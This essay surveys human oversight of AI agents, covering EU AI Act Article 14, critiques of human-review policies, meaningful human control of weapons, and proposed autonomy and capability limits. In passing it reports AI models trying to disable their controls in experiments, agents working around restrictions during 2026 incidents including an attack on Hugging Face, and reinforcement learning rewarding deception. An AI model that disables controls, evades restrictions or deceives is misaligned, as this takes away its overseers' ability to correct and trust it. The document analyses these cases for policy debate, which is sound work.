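As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14. A law signed in July 2026 postponed it from 2 August 2026, the date given in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the Council of the EU. The law's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Gardhouse and colleagues say a key reason for the delay was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were running late.

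The law also treats older systems leniently. Article 14 will apply to a hiring program that a company puts on the market before the relevant date only if someone later changes the design significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk, and an ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside Article 14. It is also hard to tell which systems are high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%.

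For agents that do fall under it, they call the article naive for assuming that people can follow what an agent is doing in real time and can halt it or reverse its actions. Someone must specify in advance what should trigger an automatic shutdown, which is difficult when an agent works in new situations. A rollback requires a safe earlier state, and there may be none to return to after an irreversible action. These are good objections to relying on a stop button, but they don't show that no agent can comply. For example, a developer could restrict an agent to reversible actions, and paragraph 3 allows such measures.

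Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the provider's duties and the deployer's. The provider must design for oversight and explain what the deployer should do. The deployer must assign competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. But in their reading, the deployer has no clear duty to set up the more complex measures that the provider specified. The hiring company could therefore receive excellent instructions for spotting unfair rankings and never build the process those instructions describe.

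### How a duty of oversight can protect a bad system

Requiring a human overseer could do harm even if everyone complied. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise that a person must keep discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require.

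Agencies can get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign each one. Giving that person real discretion often doesn't help either. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake with programs that estimate a defendant's risk. They frequently overrode recommendations to release people, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Policies for meaningful oversight often call for explanations of the program's output, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

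Green's larger objection is that the promise of human oversight makes people accept systems they would otherwise reject. Suppose a program wrongly refuses one benefit claim in five, and a city council would never let it decide claims alone. The council agrees to use it after officials promise that a caseworker will review each refusal. If the caseworkers then catch one wrong refusal in ten, the promise has led the council to adopt a bad program whose errors mostly go uncorrected.

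In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned somewhat like this council. It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is pointless.

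Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who sold and chose the system were more responsible than the officers who used it.

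This evidence is a strong reason not to assume that oversight works, but a weaker reason to conclude that it can't. Most of it concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check at the time. The overseer of a coding agent can sometimes check the facts, such as whether a folder the agent is about to delete has a backup. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the program's errors. Green calls it an "open empirical question" how far training and better design could improve oversight.

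Green doesn't want governments to let the programs decide alone. Before using a program, an agency would have to explain in writing why the program suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification.

### Meaningful human control

Opponents of autonomous weapons faced a similar problem earlier. A rule that a person must take part in each attack is easily met by having someone press a button whenever a light comes on, so they asked for "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu trace the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons. A year later it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

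In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for the idea, based on a theory of when people are responsible for what they do. The process that leads to an attack has to respond to reasons for and against it, especially strong ones. Somebody also has to accept that process as their own and answer for what it does.

Suppose a commander sends out a weapon that searches for and destroys enemy radars. If one of the radars is on a hospital roof, there is a strong reason not to attack it. The first condition fails if nothing in the process, whether the weapon, its operator or the limits on where it may fly, would respond to that reason. The second fails if the commander never understood how the weapon picks its targets and everyone else involved can say that it wasn't their decision.

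By these conditions, approving each attack is neither sufficient nor always necessary for control. An officer who approves one target after another from a list they can't check may have very little control. A commander who confines the weapon to an empty stretch of sea for one hour may have a good deal of it, even though nobody approves each attack. But limits set in advance can reflect only the reasons that somebody foresaw, and they would not protect a crew that surrenders during that hour. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who has campaigned against such weapons, therefore includes the power to suspend an attack among the requirements for meaningful control.

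The broad phrase "meaningful human control" helps governments agree on an aim for autonomous weapons, but not on a rule. Liu and Xu report that the term has no universally accepted definition and is not part of international humanitarian law, and that the United States criticises it as subjective and ambiguous. Talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference in 2026. The talks have yet to produce a binding treaty.

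Some people think a ban on such weapons would be wrong in principle. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) cites Riesen's 2022 moral case for weapons that "reliably adhere to the laws of war". If a machine obeyed those laws more reliably than frightened soldiers do, insisting on a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths. Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen doesn't say how anyone would verify this reliability. The objection seems right for now, but it would not justify a permanent ban, because someone might later find a way to verify it.

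### Calls to ban full autonomy

Adewumi and colleagues want a permanent ban on all fully autonomous AI, including weapons. On their three-level scale, a level 1 system achieves objectives that people have set, a level 2 system can also adapt to changes in its surroundings, and a level 3 system can develop its own objectives. They call AI fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight.

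Their 12 arguments cover risks from job losses to human extinction. Several concern systems that learn the wrong values in training and then resist correction. They cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which AI models that had been strongly nudged towards a goal tried to disable the controls on them. A system that can replace its goal is even more dangerous, because people may have approved it for the old goal and have no warning of the new one.

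They also point to the number of AI incidents in the news, as counted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose above 600 after ChatGPT launched. This is weak evidence that AI has become more dangerous, because the count would also rise if more people used AI or more journalists wrote about it.

An earlier paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), argues that the risks to people increase as users hand over more control. It defines an agent as fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code without limits that people have set. By this definition, a coding agent could be fully autonomous while still pursuing the programmer's goal. This definition seems the more practical one, because a company can check whether its agent runs in a sealed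 copy of the project but would have great difficulty checking whether an objective is the agent's own.

Neither proposal specifies what counts as enough oversight below the line. Adewumi and colleagues deliberately leave this to developers and others in each field. One of their 12 arguments is that people trust AI blindly. If this is true, it supports giving AI less autonomy, but it also weakens the case for the human oversight they recommend, because overseers would be prone to the same blind trust.

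A ban at level 3 might also miss incidents like the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The agents began with a task that OpenAI had set, and OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test. Lawyers could argue for years about whether the agents had developed their own objectives by the time they joined the attack. A rule about internet access and unread alerts would have been easier to apply.

### Limits that AI companies have proposed

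Some AI companies have begun to propose their own limits. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and fail a task rather than work around the rules. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the company had not yet used the draft in training and planned to have a revised version guide development from 2027.

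The rule about failing addresses a common cause of the 2026 incidents, in which agents given impossible tasks looked for a way around their restrictions. But a company has to train a model to follow a code of conduct, and a model that has learned the rule imperfectly may break it in just the unusual situations where it is needed. Removing a permission doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so a company would be wise to remove permissions as well as train the model to follow the rule.

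On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on AI's capability rather than its autonomy. AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits over time. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

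Agreed limits need a measure that every company accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

N is the number of words (in real models, pieces of words) in a test text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and raising that probability to 1/10 lowers its perplexity to 10. One clear attraction of the measure is that a company could use scaling laws to anticipate a limit.

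Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures for perplexity and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success.

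Two models may predict text equally well, but if one has also practised a million programming tasks, it will be a far more capable agent. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its agents through practice. This could make oversight harder because, as Adewumi and colleagues note, such training does not discourage deception that earns a higher reward. A company could also game the limit by training a model to write in an unusual style, which would worsen its predictions of ordinary text without making it less capable.

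These objections are serious, but they apply to how capability is measured, not to the idea of stopping at agreed points to check safeguards. A better measure might combine results from many kinds of task, but it still wouldn't show how well a company can oversee its agents. The same model could be within one company's ability to supervise and far beyond another's, so a common limit on capability can't replace limits on what each company lets its agents do.

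### The case against limits

The simplest objection is that people use agents because they want work done without supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that oversight can undermine the "core value proposition" of agents. Some supporters of full autonomy go further and see people as a bottleneck on society's progress.

This is a good argument against approving every step. It is weaker against the principle of limited autonomy, which allows long unattended runs wherever narrow permissions and backups keep the possible damage small. The limits still prevent some useful work, because an agent without internet access will fail at tasks that require it. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people would leave them feeling redundant, but this doesn't address the harm to someone waiting for a medicine that agents could have found sooner.

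A related objection is that careful companies lose customers to careless ones. Suppose one company releases a product after ten weeks because its engineers study what the agents wrote, while a rival skips this and releases after six. The rival may win the customers even if both companies would prefer that everyone took ten weeks. Limits may still be desirable, but they work better when rivals share them, which is presumably why Altman and Brockman addressed their proposal to all the leading companies.

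#### When a human check lowers accuracy

In some jobs, the machine makes better decisions without a person. Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right, and a reviewer then overrides 100 of the 1,000 at random. The reviewer will correct about ten errors and introduce about 90, so accuracy will fall from 90% to about 82%.

The reviewer makes results worse if fewer than half of their overrides correct the program's errors. When the program is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer's overrides must therefore catch errors five times as often as random overrides would. When it is wrong 1% of the time, they must do so 50 times as often. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can thus improve a mediocre program but make an excellent one worse. Green's review suggests that this is a practical problem, since people typically misjudge when to depart from a program's advice.

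The calculation counts every error equally, which suits routine decisions with modest stakes. But if one error in 1,000 would kill someone and the others would cost ten dollars each, a reviewer who reliably prevents the fatal error is worth having even if average accuracy falls. Reviewers also do less damage if they can only pause a decision and ask for a second look, rather than replace it, so someone who can't correct a machine may still be useful for stopping it.

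#### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI needs exceptional limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because a system that nobody can control makes too many errors to be worth using. They also expect controlling AI to become a large part of many people's jobs.

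They argue that people can control a machine without approving its every action or giving it perfect values. Engineers already have many other methods, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and the rule of "least privilege", under which a program gets only the permissions it needs. They also point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records fell behind. This is a fair reply to the claim that careless companies always win, although it depends on the public seeing the accidents and knowing which company caused them.

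The events of 2026 support part of this view. Ordinary engineering, such as better isolation and a working monitor, could probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face without anyone needing to understand a superintelligent mind. But OpenAI had the expertise and a strong interest in avoiding the attack, and still didn't take these steps in time, so institutions won't necessarily use suitable methods just because they exist.

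The expectation that adoption will be slow also looks doubtful in some fields. Within a few years, AI came to write most of Anthropic's new code and to help military planners prepare strikes. Hospitals and courts may well adopt AI more slowly, which would give them time to learn from early failures.

Least privilege is a way to limit autonomy, so Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with supporters of the oversight principle less about methods than about what to do before there is enough evidence. A company that follows the oversight principle keeps its agents' permissions narrow until tests show that its overseers can catch serious mistakes. A company that treats AI as a normal technology can widen those permissions sooner and correct problems as they appear. The second company will get more work done, but it is relying on being able to repair its first serious failure.
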